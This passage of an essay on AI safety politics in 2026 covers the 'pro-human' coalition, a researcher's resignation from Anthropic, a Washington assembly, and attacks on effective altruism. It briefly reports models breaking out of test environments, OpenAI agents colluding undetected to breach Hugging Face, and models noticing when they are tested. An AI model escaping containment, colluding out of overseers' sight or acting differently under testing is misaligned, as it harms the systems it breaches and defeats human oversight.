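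"Pro-human" is a useful name for this coalition because, like "pitfalls" in the 2015 letter, it lets people cooperate without agreeing on what it means. A bishop can take it to mean human dignity, a union leader jobs, and a safety researcher control over machines. But the name suits some research better than others. The declaration says that nobody should grant AI systems legal personhood or design them so that they deserve it, which is an awkward starting point for research on whether existing systems already have interests of their own.

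### Coxon's resignation

Events in the summer of 2026 made the coalition's warnings more urgent. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents worked together, undetected, to breach the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

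Coxon told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any shares. This made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, though he still owned part of OpenAI. The word "whistleblower" is misleading, because he didn't expose any wrongdoing, and he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would later force the company to "cut corners". He was also worried because models now routinely notice when researchers are testing them.

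Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). A few days later, Dario Amodei published an essay promising to rein in development of the most advanced systems so that researchers could better understand the risks. He also asked for laws to make developers more open and encourage outside audits. Altman and Musk endorsed the essay, although both run rival companies.

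### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September, a week after Coxon resigned. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that several hundred people came. Coxon was on the programme with Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) also lists the head of a teachers' union, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, a Republican senator, and Megan Garcia, whose son had died by suicide after talking to a chatbot.

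Sanders and Bannon agreed on quite a lot about the dangers of AI, but much less on what to do about them. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, describe both men warning that AI could be catastrophic and that a few billionaires had gained too much power over it. Bannon took the stage straight after Sanders and praised him for "a great job of summarizing the risk".

| | Sanders | Bannon |
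|---|---|---|
| Who should act first | Congress, by passing laws | The president, because laws would take too long |
| China | Negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Cut China off from American chips and technology |
| Companies' promises to slow down | A start, but not enough | An attempt to keep the profits and leave the public with the risks |

Sanders and Bannon gave similar reasons for conflicting policies, whereas Stix and Maas had hoped in 2021 that people with different reasons would support the same policies. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bannon proposed to "quarantine" China, which a government can hardly do while negotiating a joint pause with it.

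Their remedies would also need different research. Sanders's treaty would need a way for inspectors to check that neither country was secretly training a forbidden model, while Bannon's policy would need better ways to find smuggled chips. Some tools, such as methods for locating large collections of chips, might serve both, but only the treaty requires a method that Chinese officials would also trust.

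The Assembly's other sessions that day were about harms that the two politicians mentioned less. Parents described the conversations their children had with chatbots before killing themselves, and the actress Ashley Judd talked about bias against women, a subject missing from the declaration's principles.

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. Most other politicians with the power to act did not. Trump had just called fears about AI a hoax. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that guardrails might be necessary but that a moratorium would mean losing the race with China. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that the House was due to vote that week on a bill to protect households near data centres from higher electricity costs.

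### Whether to build a mass movement

People in AI safety had already been arguing about such alliances. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for building broad public support. For years, researchers and donors had preferred private meetings with officials, partly because they feared that publicity would encourage an AI race. This fear had some basis, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped inspire OpenAI. But AI companies can now outspend these researchers and donors. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million.

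Extinction risk draws few people to protests, which is a problem for campaigners who want to match this money with votes. A march on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 attracted a couple of hundred people at most. In a 2025 survey by the organisation Seismic, existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy, of the campaign group Humans First, therefore wants to organise around jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He sees these issues, like extinction risk, as "symptoms" of the same problem, which is that nobody can hold powerful investors and executives to account.

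Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks this would be a mistake. A movement that tries to address everybody's concerns may drop existential risk when legislators start bargaining, and the demands that rally a crowd don't always make good policy. He thinks the field's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the vague support most people already give to regulation, and that the field could lose both if a popular movement were badly run.

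The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the laboratories down.

The evidence on dilution is mixed so far. The coalition has kept the ban on superintelligence in its declaration, and Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to enact one. But the House was more willing to vote on electricity bills, as Leicht would expect. The new allies also have priorities they won't trade away. Garcia told Curi that parents wouldn't accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's safety online. Star and Griesemer had found something similar at the Berkeley museum,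 where every group was trying to enlist the others.

Polls can support either side of this argument, depending on the question. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters in February 2026 for *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), and 69 per cent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until someone proved it safe. When asked to choose, voters also preferred keeping humans in charge "with strong oversight and limits" to "fast, lightly regulated AI" by eight to one. Hardly any politician would defend the second option in those words, so the margin isn't very informative. People may well agree that superintelligence is dangerous when a pollster brings it up, and still base their vote on electricity bills.

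### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising Trump on AI, blamed public fear of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) describes this as an alleged $1 billion plot by billionaires in effective altruism, including Sam Bankman-Fried and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, to manufacture distrust of AI. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors.

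Sacks is partly right about the money. AI safety has always depended on a few donors, and Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* reports that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave away $1.25 billion in 2025. But the movement gives much more to global health than to AI safety, so that total overstates what it spends on making people afraid of AI. The claim that donors manufactured public distrust is even weaker. If they had, the public would presumably worry most about the danger that most worries the donors, but that danger came last in Seismic's survey.

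The administration's attacks on effective altruism grew much louder in the week of the Pro-Human Assembly. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" online, and one of its under-secretaries, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "pretty dystopian". In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) reports the administration's policy argument that the movement's ideas about safety would let China get ahead. In *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) describes the posts as part of an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

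A memo by an outside political adviser to Trump then began circulating in the White House, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser portrayed effective altruism as a cultish fringe that puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans, and named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network. The line about shrimp mocks the movement's interest in animal welfare.

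The method would have been familiar to the Edinburgh anatomists, and critics on the left also used it in 2023. Some on the left still attack effective altruism. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in a left-leaning magazine, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Within a month, critics had accused effective altruists both of sabotaging American technology companies and of giving those companies' owners an excuse for oligarchy, but neither accusation helps determine whether people can control a superhuman machine.

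The documented campaign against effective altruism came from government officials and Trump's political circle, who acted because they wanted to avoid regulation and had fallen out with Anthropic earlier in the year. People with money in AI joined in. Sacks is an investor, and a Democratic donor with a stake in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". Leading the Future would probably benefit if voters came to distrust AI safety. But none of this is evidence that industry groups organised or paid for the attacks.

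### The movement's replies

Effective altruists mostly answered that their critics had misunderstood them. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch the movement, writes in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer, 2026) that donors following GiveWell's advice have directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives. He adds that most people familiar with the movement's principles support it. This is only modestly reassuring, because people who choose to learn a movement's principles are more likely than others to be sympathetic.

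Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them. He also said it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the charity platform Giving What We Can, was glad that effective altruism has no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

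The attacks don't seem to have reassured the public about AI. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. The campaign may not have caused that growth, because in the same few weeks people had also heard about Coxon's resignation, and the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown.

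### Dropping the label

Many safety researchers had stopped calling themselves effective altruists well before the White House took an interest. The forum post *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once used the label and now say only that they work on AI safety. According to the post, they think effective altruism pointed them to the right problem but has nothing more to offer, and they want to build organisations and political alliances too large for a niche philosophy. The collapse of Bankman-Fried's companies gave them another reason to drop the name.

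The movement's biggest funder of AI safety also changed its name, from Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving. This is weak evidence of distance from effective altruism, because the old name didn't mention it either. The old name was also already fairly bland, unlike the one MIRI gave up, which researchers found embarrassing. A change in the foundation's grants would be much better evidence.

Dario Amodei insists that he isn't a member of the effective altruism movement. In 2025 his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, told *Wired* that she didn't "identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell said that effective altruism was "not a theme" of the company. Whatever their own beliefs, Anthropic and its leaders have connections to the movement. Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy on its first AI grants, FTX was a large early investor in the company, and Daniela Amodei is married to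 Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic too. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, so it had a strong commercial reason to avoid a label that the White House was attacking.

### Company ties and AI handover

Some people who share effective altruists' fears about AI now want to separate from them for the opposite reason. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in *AI Frontiers*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should take the lead.

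The worry about money is that organisations that study or evaluate AI companies could come to depend on the success of the businesses they are supposed to judge. Effective altruists concluded that AI safety was a top priority, and many took jobs at AI companies to work on it. Some of those companies became enormously valuable and made their staff rich, and the staff may then donate to these organisations. Stock in a company worth many billions creates a larger conflict of interest than those Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2015, which concerned grantees who shared houses with its analysts. Such donors may still want honest evaluations, but an outsider can't easily tell. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind, made the same point about the whole field in a survey quoted by Transformer.

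The second worry, about AI "handover", is that some people in the movement would let AI systems make the decisions that determine humanity's future. Dan Hendrycks made a related argument in *Suicidal Compassion*, published in the same magazine. He claims that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful machines, because they care about total happiness regardless of who or what feels it.

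This follows from some versions of utilitarianism, but many effective altruists aren't utilitarians, and someone can think a machine's suffering matters without wanting machines to rule. Hendrycks and Williams's criticism resembles Gebru and Torres's earlier attack on transhumanism and longtermism, except that Hendrycks and Williams are on the side that worries about extinction.

### Staying or leaving

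If the companies are the problem, researchers who work there have to decide whether to stay. Coxon had asked other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Safety researchers who resign deprive their employers of their skills and of the reputation for responsibility that they bring. The case for staying is much the same as the original case for Anthropic, that researchers need access to the most capable models. Also, if the most worried staff all left, less worried colleagues would make the decisions about release.

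It's hard to say whether staff have more influence by resigning or by staying. Within a week of Coxon's resignation, Amodei promised to slow down, which might suggest that resigning works, but Shepard and Birnbaum report that his two main reasons were AI's growing ability to improve itself and the attack on Hugging Face. Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon suggests that staff can also put pressure on a company without resigning.

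A large exodus would affect the research agenda as well as the companies. Researchers outside the companies could still design treaties, test released products and study models that anyone can download, but they would find it much harder to monitor a company's newest system during training.

### Changes in research

The new alliances have clearly changed the politics of AI safety, but there is little evidence yet that they have changed the research. They have mainly produced statements, bills, polls and public events. Signing the declaration did not commit anyone to funding research, and a researcher who wants to work on its 33 principles would still have to find a funder.

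The most direct test of whether the alliances have influenced the agenda would be what funders ask for. It would be good evidence of influence if funders started inviting proposals on how to verify a pause soon after politicians began to demand one, and offered less money for work that companies find useful. No such shift is documented so far, but it may be too early to see one, since the Assembly took place less than three months before December 2026. A small sign of influence is that at least one research report took the 2025 statement as its starting point and described what a prohibition on superintelligence could look like in practice.

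AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally and what people would owe them if they did, is a harder case. The forum post *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* proposes that the movement take up neglected subjects beyond traditional AI safety, including AI welfare, the character of AI systems, and the concentration of power among humans. Many of the new allies would welcome work on concentration of power. But the declaration's signatories oppose legal personhood for AI, several American states have moved to ban it, and the White House memo's author ridiculed concern for "machine minds". A safety organisation that wants support from bishops and populists has good reason to avoid AI welfare, so research on it may be left mostly to people who still call themselves effective altruists.

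The clearest change is in how some organisations spend their time. MIRI spent its early years proving theorems about ideal agents, but its leaders have since turned sharply towards public outreach. In February 2026, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, met Sanders at the group's Berkeley offices. That month the Future of Life Institute, which funded 37 research projects in 2015, launched a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation.

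One of the institute's new partnerships could eventually help researchers. In March 2026 Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, directed state agencies to work with the institute on harm from AI companion apps, partly by creating a form for residents to report it. If enough people fill it in and Florida lets outsiders study the answers, safety researchers would have the kind of real-world failure records that Raji and Dobbe had asked them to start from.
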